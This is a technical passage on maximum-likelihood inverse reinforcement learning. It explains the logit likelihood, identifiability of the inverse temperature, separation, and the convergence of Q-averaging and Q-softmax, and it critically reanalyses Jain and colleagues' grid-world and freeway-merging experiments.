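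Let the later policy be to take whenever the expert reaches B. Then ψ(B, take) = 1, and every count in C is 0. Working backwards,

ψ(A, L) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.72

and ψ(A, R) = 0. If θ is the weight on the feature, L has a Q-value of 0.72θ and R has a Q-value of 0.

The count depends on the later policy as well as on T. If the agent chose at random in B, as Q-averaging in effect assumes, the count would halve to 0.36, and the weight would have to double to explain the same choices.

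### The likelihood as an ordinary logit

Putting these Q-values into the Boltzmann policy gives

π_θ(s, a) = exp(β Σ_k θ_k ψ_k(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(β Σ_k θ_k ψ_k(s, a'))

This is a multinomial logit, the standard statistical model of a choice among a few alternatives. A transport economist might use it to explain why commuters choose the bus or the car, with price and travel time as the explanatory variables, or *regressors*. Here the regressors are the discounted feature counts, and they contain all of the model's assumptions about the future. *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (Adusumilli and Eckardt, 2019) maximizes a likelihood of this form. Its likelihood also has a term for the value of the expert's future preference shocks, calculated from her choice probabilities, but that term has no unknown weight and doesn't change the argument.

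One recorded choice of a in s contributes the following to the log-likelihood:

β Σ_k θ_k ψ_k(s, a) − log Σ_a' exp(β Σ_k θ_k ψ_k(s, a'))

The first part is a straight line in each weight. The second part subtracts a log-sum-exp, which curves upwards, so the whole expression curves downwards or is straight. This property is called *concavity*, and a sum of such expressions has it too. The log-likelihood therefore has no false peaks. If no small change to the weights improves the fit, no large change does either. Course notes from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, credit the result for the logit to a 1974 paper by the economist Daniel McFadden. Concavity allows a flat top, so the best weights are unique only if the counts differ enough between actions.

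The gradient is also simple. Because the derivative of Q with respect to θ_k is now just ψ_k, the general formula for one recorded choice becomes

β [ψ_k(s, a) − Σ_a' π_θ(s, a') ψ_k(s, a')]

In words, it is the count for the chosen action minus the average count over all actions, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If the expert keeps choosing actions that lead to more of a feature than this average, the weight on that feature goes up.

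Suppose the expert chooses L 75 times out of 100 in state A. At θ = 0 the model gives each action a probability of 50%, so the average count is 0.36. Each choice of L contributes 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36, and each choice of R contributes −0.36. The total is 75 × 0.36 − 25 × 0.36 = 18, which is positive, so θ should rise. It stops rising when the predicted probability of L reaches 75%. At that point the difference between the two Q-values is log(75/25) = 1.099, and

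θ = 1.099/0.72 = 1.53

The log-likelihood is 75 log 0.75 + 25 log 0.25 = −56.2.

Suppose another analyst wrongly assumes that L always leads to B. For this analyst, ψ(A, L) is 0.9, so the estimated weight is 1.099/0.9 = 1.22. The predicted probability of L is still 75%, and the log-likelihood is still −56.2. The data determine only the product of the weight and the count, so an error in the count causes an opposite error in the weight without changing the fit.

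The analyst with the wrong transition function will even appear to have the more precise estimate. The standard error (the typical size of sampling error) is about 0.26 with the wrong function and 0.32 with the right one. It is smaller because the curvature of the log-likelihood depends on how much the counts differ between actions, and the wrong function exaggerates that difference.

Evidence of the mistake could appear in the recorded next states or in the expert's choices in B. About 15 of the 75 choices of L should have led to C, which the wrong analyst considers impossible. The full likelihood would expose this immediately, but the partial likelihood leaves out the next states. Nothing follows the choices in B, so they can be used to estimate θ without T. A weight of 1.53 predicts that the expert takes 82% of the time, and a weight of 1.22 predicts 77%. With about 60 visits to B, however,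 a typical sampling error is five percentage points, so this check would probably not show which weight is right.

### When later choices depend on the weights too

Holding the later policy fixed keeps the mathematics simple, but it is a strange assumption about a person. Someone who puts more weight on the feature would presumably be more likely to take it when they reach B, which makes L more attractive. If the later policy depends on the weights, Q is no longer linear in them.

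Suppose the expert will make the best choice in B, whatever the weight is. Then the Q-value of L is 0.72θ if θ is positive, as before, and 0 if θ is negative, since the expert would avoid a feature with a negative weight. L and R are therefore equally good for every negative θ, and the log-likelihood of the choices in A is flat there at 100 log 0.5 = −69.3. Because this log-likelihood is not concave, its gradient can be zero away from the maximum. A gradient-based algorithm that starts at θ = −1 and uses only these choices stays there, although the best weight is 1.53.

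Ratia and colleagues use this version, which takes the best action at every later step. The derivative of Q with respect to θ_k is then ψ_k for the current best policy, except at points where the best action changes. They compare several ways of computing it in the sailing task, all with a known transition function. Running the full recursion took 332 seconds for 100 updates. Solving for the counts with the policy held fixed took 53 seconds, and looking only one step ahead took 35. In all three cases, the learned policy collected the same true reward as the expert, −11.76. A rough derivative was good enough for this task, probably because the algorithm still solved for Q properly after every update.

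In maximum causal entropy IRL, later choices follow the Boltzmann policy too, and the soft Bellman equation gives the Q-values. State B is then worth log(1 + exp θ) and state C is worth log 2, so the difference between L and R is

Q(A, L) − Q(A, R) = 0.72 × [log(1 + exp θ) − log 2]

Setting this equal to 1.099 gives θ = 2.10, compared with 1.53 for an expert who always takes the reward. The weight must be larger because this expert sometimes leaves the reward in B, and because reaching B is worth less when C also has a value of log 2. The log-likelihood is again −56.2.

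This version also shows why the causal-entropy gradient compares feature totals. For one recorded choice, the gradient is still the count for the chosen action minus the average over actions, although the analyst must recalculate the counts for each new policy. Gleave and Toyer add up these differences along whole trajectories. Each action's count includes a forecast of later features, which the next step subtracts. When the recorded transitions match T, the forecasts cancel on average, leaving the expert's average discounted feature total minus the model's.

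When the later policy is fixed, the comparison is between actions within each recorded state, whereas under causal entropy it is between the expert's and the model's whole trajectories from the first state.

For example, suppose the 75 choices of L led to B exactly 60 times, and the expert took the feature on 48 of those visits. The expert's average discounted total is then 0.9 × 48/100 = 0.432. The causal-entropy model produces the same total when θ is about 1.74, but it matches neither of the expert's choice rates. It predicts that the expert chooses L 70% of the time, compared with the observed 75%, and takes the feature on 85% of visits to B, compared with the observed 80%. A higher θ would fit the choices in A better and a lower θ would fit the choices in B better, and the two effects balance exactly at 1.74.

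When γ is below 1, the equivalence requires a *discounted* likelihood, which multiplies the log-probability of the action at step t by γ^t, so later choices count for less. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) also defines maximum-likelihood IRL this way. With the ordinary likelihood, the estimate in the example would be 1.72 instead of 1.74. The difference could be much larger for long demonstrations, because with γ = 0.99, a choice 300 steps in counts only about 5% as much as the first.

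### Why the scale of the weights is arbitrary

The inverse temperature β multiplies the weights, so the likelihood depends only on their product. Setting β to 0.01, the value Jain and colleagues use, would change the estimate in the example from 1.53 to 153 without changing any predicted probability. Interpreting the size of a weight therefore requires knowing β.

This limits how an analyst can compare people. Suppose a second expert chooses L 90% of the time. With β = 1, the estimated weight is log 9/0.72 = 3.05, exactly twice the first expert's. We can't tell from the choices whether the second expert wants the feature twice as much, or wants it equally and chooses half as erratically.

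The usual solution is to fix β at a chosen value. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides *Multinomial logit* set the scale to 1 but warn that a parameter can exist even if the data cannot identify it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also treats β as given when it proves which aspects of the reward a Boltzmann policy determines.

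Ratia and colleagues instead require the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. This also removes the ambiguity, but an analyst who then fixes β as well assumes in advance how consistent the expert is, so β has to be right. In the three-state example, θ would have to equal 1, and with β = 1 the model would predict L only 67% of the time. Matching the observed 75% would require β = 1.53.

Ratios between weights are more informative, because β cancels. If the weight on safety is twice the weight on travel time, driver A will give up two steps of progress for one step of safety, whether the estimates are 2 and 1 or 200 and 100. This assumes that she is equally consistent about every feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) relaxes that assumption by giving each feature its own β_i, which reflects how reliably the person attends to it. If β_i is close to zero, the demonstrations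 contain little information about that feature's weight. A driver who cares about cyclists but rarely notices them would drive much like one who doesn't care, and the ratio of the fitted weights would be misleading.

### When the expert is perfectly predictable

Now suppose the expert chooses L all 100 times. With the later policy held at "take", the log-likelihood is −100 log(1 + exp(−0.72θ)). It is −2.7 at θ = 5 and −0.07 at θ = 10, and it keeps rising toward zero as θ increases, so no finite weight maximizes it. An optimization algorithm will still return a weight, but its value depends on when the algorithm stops.

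Occasional departures from the best action reveal how strong a preference is. An expert who chooses R once in 100 times gives a finite estimate of (log 99)/0.72 ≈ 6.4. Without that one exception, the analyst can conclude only that the weight is positive and probably large. This can make preference strength hard to estimate in IRL, because demonstrators often try to be consistent. Jain and colleagues, for instance, recorded their grid-world demonstrations by following an optimal policy.

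Statisticians call the problem *separation*. *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021) credits Albert and Anderson with showing in 1984 that separation is necessary and sufficient for at least one logit estimate to be infinite. In IRL, separation means that some set of weights gives the expert's action a Q-value at least as high as every alternative's in every recorded choice, and strictly higher than at least one alternative's in at least one choice. Multiplying those weights by ever larger numbers then keeps improving the fit.

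More data doesn't necessarily prevent infinite estimates. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports them for a probit, a close relative of the logit, with about 5.5 million observations and only 37 regressors. The paper also notes that linear programming can detect separation before any fitting. If the later policy is fixed, an IRL analyst can run this check as soon as the discounted feature counts are available.

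Separation often affects only some of the weights. Suppose driver A considers only the present step and never accelerates with less than 35 feet to the car ahead. The estimated weight on safety will grow without limit. But at larger gaps the safety feature is 1 for every action, so her choices there depend only on the other weights. If she sometimes brakes and sometimes doesn't when a car is merging, the weight on travel time has a finite estimate. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) shows that we can drop the separated observations and still estimate the coefficients not involved in the separation.

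Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. In the example with 100 choices of L, a penalty of 0.05θ² gives an estimate of about 6.5. A penalty a tenth as strong gives about 9.2, and the expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

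## Fitting the weights with Q-averaging or Q-softmax

If the expert's later policy stays fixed, fitting the weights is an ordinary logit, but computing the discounted feature counts still requires the transition function T. Jain and colleagues avoid T by adapting *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns Q-values from individual transitions. Their two versions, *Q-averaging* and *Q-softmax*, differ only in how they value the next state.

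### Replacing the maximum in Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with one Q-value for each state-action pair. When action a leads from s to s', it moves one entry part of the way towards a new estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R_θ(s, a) + γ max_a' Q(s', a')]

The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate. Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best Q-value in the next state is 6 and γ is 0.99. The new estimate is 6.94, and with α = 0.1 the entry rises to about 5.19. The formula doesn't need T because more likely outcomes produce more updates. If driver B merges smoothly 80% of the time when driver A brakes lightly, about 80% of the updates for light braking use that outcome.

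Maximum likelihood also needs the derivative of each Q-value with respect to each weight. With the maximum, the Q-function is continuous in the weights but has kinks. Jain and colleagues replace the maximum because, they write, it makes the Q-function discontinuous and therefore not differentiable, which isn't quite right. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) prove that if no reward changes by more than some amount, no optimal Q-value changes by more than that amount divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, changing every reward by at most 0.01 changes each Q-value by at most 1.

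The three-state example has such a kink when the expert will make the best choice in state B. The Q-value of action L is continuous at θ = 0, but its slope changes there from 0 to 0.72.

Neu and Szepesvári also show that the derivative exists everywhere except on a set of weights of measure zero, which a randomly chosen starting point will almost never hit. They combine this derivative with a Boltzmann policy and fit rewards by gradient descent, so a gradient method can work without replacing the maximum. Replacing it is still convenient because the derivative then no longer changes abruptly when the best action changes.

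### The procedure

Both algorithms take the states, actions, discount factor, features and demonstrations as inputs. The analyst also chooses the inverse temperature β, the learning rate α, a step size for the weights and a tolerance ε. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw random starting weights (between −1 and 1 in the grid-world experiments) and set every Q-value to zero.
2. Compute the reward R_θ from the current weights.
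3. Update the Q-values and their derivatives repeatedly, until the Q-values change by less than ε(1 − γ)/γ from one round to the next.
4. Put the Q-values into the Boltzmann policy and compute the log-likelihood of the demonstrations.
5. Compute the gradient of the log-likelihood and move each weight a step along it.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the log-likelihood has changed by less than ε(1 − γ)/γ since the last time.

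Write D_k(s, a) for the derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to θ_k, and n for the number of actions. In step 3, Q-averaging values the next state at the plain average of its Q-values:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R_θ(s, a) + (γ/n) Σ_a' Q(s', a')]

D_k(s, a) ← (1 − α) D_k(s, a) + α [φ_k(s, a) + (γ/n) Σ_a' D_k(s', a')]

The second line is the derivative of the first, with the feature φ_k in place of the reward.

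Q-softmax weights each Q-value by the probability that the expert will choose that action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R_θ(s, a) + γ Σ_a' π_θ(s', a') Q(s', a')]

D_k(s, a) ← (1 − α) D_k(s, a) + α [φ_k(s, a) + γ Σ_a' (π_θ(s', a') D_k(s', a') + Q(s', a') ∂π_θ(s', a')/∂θ_k)]

The derivative has an extra term because changing a weight also changes how likely the expert is to choose each action later. The probabilities and their derivatives on the right-hand side come from the previous round.

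Step 5 puts these derivatives into the usual gradient of a Boltzmann likelihood.

### What Q-averaging computes

The plain average of the next state's Q-values is the expected value of picking the next action uniformly at random. Q-averaging therefore computes the value of taking an action now and choosing every later action at random. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't match the Boltzmann policy, which they still use for the expert's current choice.

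The advantage is that the Q-values converge to a unique answer. A plain average, like the log-sum-exp, never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Asadi and Littman (2016) call this property *non-expansion* in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*.

Averaging also simplifies the fitting. Jain and colleagues don't mention this, but it follows from their update. Averaging treats later actions as random, and this random policy doesn't depend on the weights. Once Q has converged on a fixed set of transitions, each Q-value is therefore a weighted sum of discounted feature counts, and the log-likelihood has the concave logit form. The derivatives D_k converge to those counts, so an analyst can run step 3 once and give the results to standard logit software.

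Q-values computed under a random policy can help infer an expert's plans, because choosing the action with the highest such value is often optimal. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed exact Q-values for 155 deterministic environments, including Atari games and grid worlds. In about two-thirds of them, always picking the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy was optimal. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), reports that the same approach approximately solves more than half of the environments in versions with random "sticky" actions.

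*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing the action with the highest Q-value under a random policy always works in one special case. The transitions must be deterministic, no two paths may lead to the same state, and the only reward must be a fixed amount for finishing correctly. An action's Q-value is then proportional to the chance of reaching a correct ending by acting randomly afterwards. If that value is above zero, a correct ending is still reachable, and choosing the highest value at every step will lead to one.

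A freeway doesn't meet these conditions, and averaging can get the order of actions wrong. Suppose braking leads to a state where one of five actions earns 10 and the others earn nothing, while holding speed leads to a state where every action earns 3. A competent driver would brake and earn the 10. Averaging values the two next states at 2 and 3, so it predicts she will probably hold her speed. If the recordings show her braking most of the time, the fit has to raise the reward of 10 above 15 or lower the rewards of 3.

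IRL also needs accurate differences between Q-values, because the Boltzmann policy depends on them. A method can rank every action correctly and still infer the wrong weights if these differences are wrong.

### Why Q-softmax may not converge

The Boltzmann-weighted mean looks more realistic, because it assumes the expert will go on making sensible choices. However, as in Vroman's model-based sweeps, errors can grow from one round to the next. The extra term in the derivative shows why. The total effect of Q(s', a') on the value of the next state is

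π_θ(s', a') [1 + β (Q(s', a') − M)]

where M is the Boltzmann-weighted mean. Raising the Q-value of a good action increases the mean directly and also makes the expert more likely to choose that action. The two effects together can exceed 1.

Suppose a state has two actions. Staying earns θ = 0.25 and leads back to the same state, while leaving earns nothing and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the Q-value of staying must satisfy

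Q = 0.25 + 0.99 × π(stay) × Q

If the updates start from Q = 0, they settle at about 0.78, and the predicted chance of staying is 69%. If they start from Q = 3, they settle at 25, and the predicted chance is almost 100%. Both answers are consistent because staying is worth more to someone who is likely to keep staying. The same weight therefore produces two predictions, and its likelihood depends on where the updates start.

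If θ is raised gradually, with the Q-values starting from zero each time, the predicted chance of staying is 78% at θ = 0.288. By θ = 0.29 the lower solution has vanished, and the prediction jumps to almost 100%. The smooth replacement for the maximum can thus make the Q-function discontinuous, whereas the maximum only put a kink in it.

The published algorithm sets Q to zero only once and then reuses the table from the previous weights. If a step in the weights takes θ above 0.29 and a later step brings it back to 0.25, the Q-value will stay near 25. Resetting the table to zero before each round of updates would differ from the published algorithm, but it would at least make the prediction depend only on the current weights.

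Asadi and Littman found two solutions in a problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98, at β = 16.55. They also tested the Boltzmann mean on 200 randomly generated problems. It did not converge within 1,000 rounds in 8 of them and had more than one solution in 3.

Failures were therefore uncommon, and the rule can work well in practice. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that deep Q-networks, which learn Q-values with a neural network, scored better when a Boltzmann mean replaced the maximum in their training targets. But reinforcement learning only has to produce a good final policy. In IRL, an analyst compares likelihoods across many sets of weights, which is only meaningful if each set has a single likelihood.

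In the more recent *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimate the best achievable average reward from logged data that includes the rewards. They also put a softmax inside the Bellman equation and still have to prove that the solution is unique, which they do under an identification condition.

The Boltzmann mean is a non-expansion when the Q-values in each state differ by at most 1/β, because none of the effects in the formula above is then negative and they always add up to 1. With β = 0.01, the value Jain and colleagues use, the Q-values in a state can differ by up to 100.

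Asadi and Littman propose an alternative that always converges, which they call *mellowmax*:

(1/ω) log [(1/n) Σ_a' exp(ω Q(s', a'))]

It approaches the plain average as ω approaches zero and the maximum as ω grows. They suggest inverse reinforcement learning as a natural use for it, and Jain and colleagues mention it in a footnote as something to investigate.

If ω = β, mellowmax equals the log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equation minus (log n)/β. When every state has the same number of actions and every episode has the same length, this subtraction lowers all the Q-values in a state equally, so it doesn't affect the predicted choices. It does affect them when episodes can end early, because the log-sum-exp adds a bonus for each further choice, which favours longer episodes. Asadi and Littman also pair mellowmax with a different policy, in which β varies from state to state so that the average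 Q-value under the policy equals the mellowmax.

### How much the choice of rule matters

In the three-state example, only L can lead to the feature in B. With θ = 2, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the value of B is 1 under averaging, 1.76 under the Boltzmann mean and 2 under the maximum, while the value of C is 0 under all three. Under the log-sum-exp, the value of B is 2.13 and that of C is 0.69. The advantage of L is 0.72 times the difference between the values of B and C.

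| Value of the next state | Effect of each next Q-value on it | Always converges | Chance of L when θ = 2 | Weight inferred from choices in A if the expert uses log-sum-exp with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (Q-averaging) | 1/n | Yes | 67% | 2.87 |
| Boltzmann-weighted mean (Q-softmax) | π [1 + β(Q − M)] | No | 78% | 1.70 |
| Maximum | 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | Yes | 81% | 1.43 |
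| Log-sum-exp (soft Bellman equation) | π | Yes | 74% | 2.00 |

Suppose the expert follows the soft Bellman equation with a weight of 2. She chooses L 74% of the time, so her Q-values differ by 1.03. Under averaging the difference is 0.36θ, so the estimate is 1.03/0.36 = 2.87. Averaging underestimates how well the expert will use the opportunity in B, so the weight must be higher to explain why she tries to get there. The Boltzmann mean and the maximum overestimate this, so their estimates of the weight are too low.

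Nothing follows the choices in B, so fitting them alone gives the correct estimate of 2 under every rule. If an analyst uses averaging to fit all the choices at once, the estimate is a compromise, about 2.28 for 100 demonstrations in the expected proportions. With this estimate, the model predicts that the expert chooses L 69% of the time and takes the feature on 91% of visits to B, compared with true figures of 74% and 88%.

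The analyst could therefore check the rule by fitting early and late choices separately and comparing the weights. With 100 demonstrations, though, the gap of 0.87 between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.75, so the analyst would need several hundred to see the gap clearly.

Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the rule adjustable with one parameter, b, for the randomness of the present choice and another, k, for later choices. The next state's value is (1/k) log Σ_a' exp(k Q(s', a')), which approaches the maximum Q-value as k grows. The model can therefore treat an expert's present choice as erratic while assuming that later choices will be good. They choose k and b for each application, and use b = 1 when nothing better is known.

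Of the four rules, the log-sum-exp has the most convenient properties for fitting. It always converges, it has no kinks, and its derivative uses the choice probabilities themselves. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the first three derivatives of the optimal entropy-regularized value when the reward is linear in the weights. Replacing the average in Jain and colleagues' update with a log-sum-exp is easy when transitions are deterministic. Averaging is still simpler to fit, because only its feature counts never change with the weights.

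### Local optima and stopping too early

Jain and colleagues found that some weights varied widely between runs. They attribute this to runs converging to different local optima, which they blame on the stopping rule. With Q-averaging, the log-likelihood is concave if Q has converged and every run uses the same transitions, so local optima can't explain the variation in that case.

The stopping rule alone could produce the same variation. Suppose the expert chooses L 75 times out of 100, and an analyst uses averaging with β = 0.01. The best weight is about 305, with a log-likelihood of −56.2. At θ = 0 the log-likelihood is −69.3 and the gradient is only 0.09, so with a step size of 1 the weight moves to 0.09 and the log-likelihood rises by 0.008. If ε = 0.1, the rule stops the search when the improvement is below 0.011, so the run ends almost immediately, close to wherever it started.

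With β = 1, the best weight is 3.05 and the gradient at zero is 9, so the same step size would overshoot to 9. In general, dividing β by 100 requires a step size 10,000 times as large, because the gradient is 100 times smaller and the best weight is 100 times further from zero. Jain and colleagues use a "dynamic" step size but don't give a formula for it.

A better stopping test is to compare the model's feature counts with the expert's, because feature counts don't depend on β. At θ = 0, the model predicts an average count of 0.18 per choice, but the expert's average is 0.27, so the fit clearly isn't finished.

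Separation could also make the final weights vary between runs. If some combinations of weights don't affect the likelihood, the weights would vary too, but the final log-likelihoods would agree. If the log-likelihoods differ, at least some runs probably stopped early.

The threshold in step 3 can also stop the updates too early. When α = 1, stopping once the largest change is below ε(1 − γ)/γ ensures every Q-value is within ε of its final value. But Jain and colleagues used α = 0.01 for the freeway merge, with γ = 0.99. Each entry then moves only 1% of the way to its new estimate, so the changes can be small while the Q-values are still far from their final values. The remaining error can be about 100 times ε, and shrinking it by a factor of 100 can take 46,000 rounds, even with deterministic transitions.

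When outcomes are random, a larger learning rate α makes Q-values converge faster but fluctuate more. In the three-state example with θ = 2, if each update draws a fresh next state, the Q-value of L under Q-averaging fluctuates around 0.72 by about 0.03 with α = 0.01 and about 0.08 with α = 0.1. Gradually reducing α removes this noise. With a fixed log, an analyst can avoid the noise by solving the equations for the feature counts directly.

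Q-softmax can have local optima even when its Q-values converge. In the example with 75 choices of L and β = 1, the best weight is 1.78. But if the search starts below −1.28 and uses only the choices in A, the gradient points away from this value. Someone who strongly dislikes the feature will almost always avoid it in B, so reaching B does them little harm. An even stronger dislike brings the probability of L back up towards 50%, so the search keeps lowering the weight.

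The usual remedy, which Li and colleagues use, is to run gradient ascent from several random starting weights and keep the reward with the highest log-likelihood. These restarts help only if the starting weights are spread widely enough. With β = 0.01, the turning point in the example moves from −1.28 to −128, so restarts from weights between −1 and 1 would never find it. For Q-averaging, restarts are mainly useful for checking that the search has finished.

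### Exploding gradients and the choice of β

Jain and colleagues report that large values of β made the gradients explode, so they had to use 0.01. They attribute this to the exponentials in the formula for the policy's derivative. *Maximum Likelihood Approach For Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, 2017), an earlier version of the work, used β = 10 for the grid world and 0.01 for the freeway.

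Part of this problem is numerical. If an expert earns 1 per step and γ = 0.99, Q-values can reach 100. With β = 10, the computer must calculate exp(1000), but double-precision numbers overflow just above exp(709). Subtracting the largest Q-value in the state before taking exponentials prevents the overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Asadi and Littman recommend the same shift for mellowmax. Neu and Szepesvári write the derivative of the policy using only β, the choice probabilities and the derivatives of Q, so no large exponentials remain.

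After that fix, the gradient for Q-averaging is bounded. With features equal to 0 or 1, each derivative D_k lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so one recorded choice contributes at most 100β to each component of the gradient. Gradients this large may require a smaller step size, but the bound grows only in proportion to β.

With Q-softmax, the derivative can grow without limit as θ approaches a jump. This happens in the example of staying or leaving, where the derivative is about 6 at θ = 0.25 and about 57 at θ = 0.288.

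A small β only delays these problems, because the weights grow to compensate and the exponentials become as large as before. Jain and colleagues suggest that a small β makes the Q-values of the two methods similar but leaves their gradients quite different. In the three-state example with β = 0.01, however, both the values and the gradients start out similar and differ only as the weights grow. At θ = 2, the value of B is 1.00 under averaging and 1.01 under the Boltzmann mean, and the derivatives are 0.50 and 0.51. At θ = 200, the values are 100 and 176, and the derivatives are 0.50 and 1.09.

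### Next states for actions the expert never took

Both updates need a next state s' for every action. The published algorithm updates all state-action pairs "using Boltzmann exploration", which would normally mean trying actions in the environment and observing the resulting states. But its inputs include no simulator or any source of transitions other than the demonstrations.

Jain's 2017 thesis gives a clearer account, in which the algorithm updates Q only for the state-action pairs in the expert's trajectories. Jain also samples next states for every action, 100 at a time from a simple motion model with noise, but only to build the transition function for the model-based method used as a comparison. The 2019 paper is consistent with this account. It says its methods can't infer that the expert dislikes the blue squares in the noisy grid world because they have neither the true transitions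 nor any trajectories from non-experts.

The thesis gives no rule for the Q-values of the other actions. If they stay at their starting value of zero, the fit can mistake missing data for a preference. Suppose all five actions always earn the same reward r, and the recordings contain one action in each state of a long trajectory. The expert has no reason to prefer any action, so each should have a probability of 20%. But the recorded action's Q-value satisfies

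Q = r + 0.99 × Q/5

which gives Q = 1.25r, while the unrecorded actions remain at zero. With r = 2 and β = 1, the predicted probability of the recorded action is 75%. Raising r pushes it closer to 100%, so the likelihood keeps improving even though the expert has no preferences at all. Setting each unrecorded Q-value to its immediate reward barely helps, because the recorded action still has an advantage of 1.23r.

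The concavity result still holds here, because the starting values are either zero or linear in the weights. The fit will therefore find the best weights for these Q-values, but the Q-values are wrong.

The thesis also uses a different update from the 2019 paper, multiplying the next-state term by (1 − γ^(k−1))/(1 − γ), where k is the round number. With γ = 0.99, this factor approaches 100 as k grows, so the average next-state value ends up with a weight of about 99 and the updates need not converge. The convergence argument applies only to the 2019 version, which drops the factor.

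Q-averaging could fill in many of the missing next states from other drivers' transitions without changing its formulas. Jain and colleagues had 260 trajectories from the same stretch of freeway, but fitted their model to only the 12 in which driver A accelerated frequently. The other 248 could have supplied next states for braking.

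## What the tests of Q-averaging and Q-softmax found

Jain and colleagues tested both algorithms on a small grid world and on the freeway recordings. They compared them with relative entropy IRL and with the model-based maximum-likelihood method of Babeş-Vroman and her co-authors. Q-averaging had the highest log-likelihood in every test, and in their 2019 paper Jain and colleagues called it the new state of the art for model-free IRL. The fitted weights are less convincing, because in one test Q-averaging gave a large positive reward to the cells the expert was trying to avoid.

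### The two experiments

The grid has 5 × 5 cells in five colours, and the reward has one feature per colour. The expert can move in four directions and must reach the nearest corner while avoiding blue cells. In one version every move succeeds, and in the other the agent slips sideways 10% of the time. Jain and colleagues recorded 20 trajectories in each version by following an optimal policy, then removed repeats, leaving 12 without slipping and 14 with it. They ran each method 30 times from random starting weights between −1 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01.

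The two older methods were given extra information. The model-based method received the exact transition function T, and relative entropy IRL received trajectories from an agent that moved at random. Relative entropy IRL doesn't maximize this likelihood, so the experimenters solved for the best policy under its fitted reward and then calculated a log-likelihood.

The freeway data come from NGSIM, a US government programme that filmed about 1,640 feet of Interstate 80 near San Francisco from the top of a 30-storey building. Jain and colleagues picked 12 of the 260 trajectories in which driver A accelerated often, behaviour they considered risky. They fitted the 1,250-state merging model to these 12 and ran each method 10 times. The test was ambitious for its time, when, according to Arora and Doshi, IRL methods did not scale reasonably beyond a few dozen states.

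The true transition model T for a freeway is unknown, so the experimenters estimated it for the model-based method by counting transitions in the 12 trajectories. For states missing from the recordings, they predicted the next state with simple equations of motion. Relative entropy IRL used a random selection of the 260 trajectories as its non-expert data.

The table shows average log-likelihoods, where closer to zero is better. The percentages give the equivalent probability per recorded action, based on estimates, explained below, of the number of actions.

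| Method | Grid, no slipping | Grid, 10% slipping | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-averaging | −29.25 (41%) | −40.49 (46%) | −1,891 (20.6%) |
| Model-based | −36.50 (33%) | −45.05 (42%) | −1,927 (20.0%) |
| Q-softmax | −40.39 (29%) | −57.35 (33%) | −1,915 (20.2%) |
| Relative entropy | −43.58 (27%) | −72.11 (25%) | −1,920 (20.1%) |
| Random choice (estimated) | −45.7 (25%) | −72.1 (25%) | −1,927 (20.0%) |

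Jain and colleagues report that the differences they tested were statistically significant at the 99% level. However, all the trials used the same expert demonstrations and differed mainly in their starting weights. The tests therefore suggest that rerunning the methods would produce the same ranking, but they provide no evidence about other drivers.

### How the scores compare with random choice

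Neither the 2019 paper nor Jain's 2017 thesis gives the number of recorded actions, which is needed to calculate what random choice would score. The published averages and standard deviations allow a good estimate for the grid.

In the tests without slipping, Q-averaging's average weights for the four colours other than blue are 152, 92, 1,526 and 152, each with a standard deviation of about 40% of its average. Jain and colleagues attribute the variation to different local optima, but there is no obvious reason why these would make all four weights vary in the same proportion. A simpler explanation is that 26 of the 30 runs reached the same weights and the other four stopped almost where they started, which would make the standard deviation 39.9% of the average for every colour.

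The log-likelihoods also fit this explanation. An average of −29.25 with a standard deviation of 6.59 implies about −26.7 for the 26 successful runs and −45.77 for the four that stalled. The same calculation suggests that three model-based runs stalled at −45.70 and eleven Q-softmax runs at −45.75.

With β = 0.01 and weights near zero, a model gives each of the four moves a probability of about 25%. Each recorded move then contributes log(1/4), or −1.386, so 33 moves contribute −45.75. This explanation is a reconstruction, but three methods would be very unlikely to agree so closely by chance. It also supports the earlier suspicion that the stopping rule ended some runs too soon.

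With slipping, the model-based results imply a score of about −71.8 for stalled runs, close to the −72.1 expected from choosing each of 52 moves at random. Relative entropy IRL scored −72.11, so its predictions were no better than guessing.

The freeway estimate is rougher. The model-based runs all stopped after fewer than 25 iterations, with average weights below 0.5, so they probably still gave each of the five actions a probability of about 20%. Their score of −1,927 would then correspond to about 1,197 recorded actions. At ten video frames per second, that is about two minutes of driving in total, or ten seconds per driver.

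On that estimate, Q-averaging raised the typical probability of a recorded action only from 20% to 20.6%. A model with no reward function might do much better. For example, if the drivers braked hard 5% of the time, braked lightly 25%, held their speed 25%, accelerated lightly 35% and accelerated hard 10%, a model that predicted these percentages in every state would score about −1,724. The experimenters didn't report a baseline of this kind, so although Q-averaging did better than three weak competitors, the freeway result doesn't show that the method explained how people drive.

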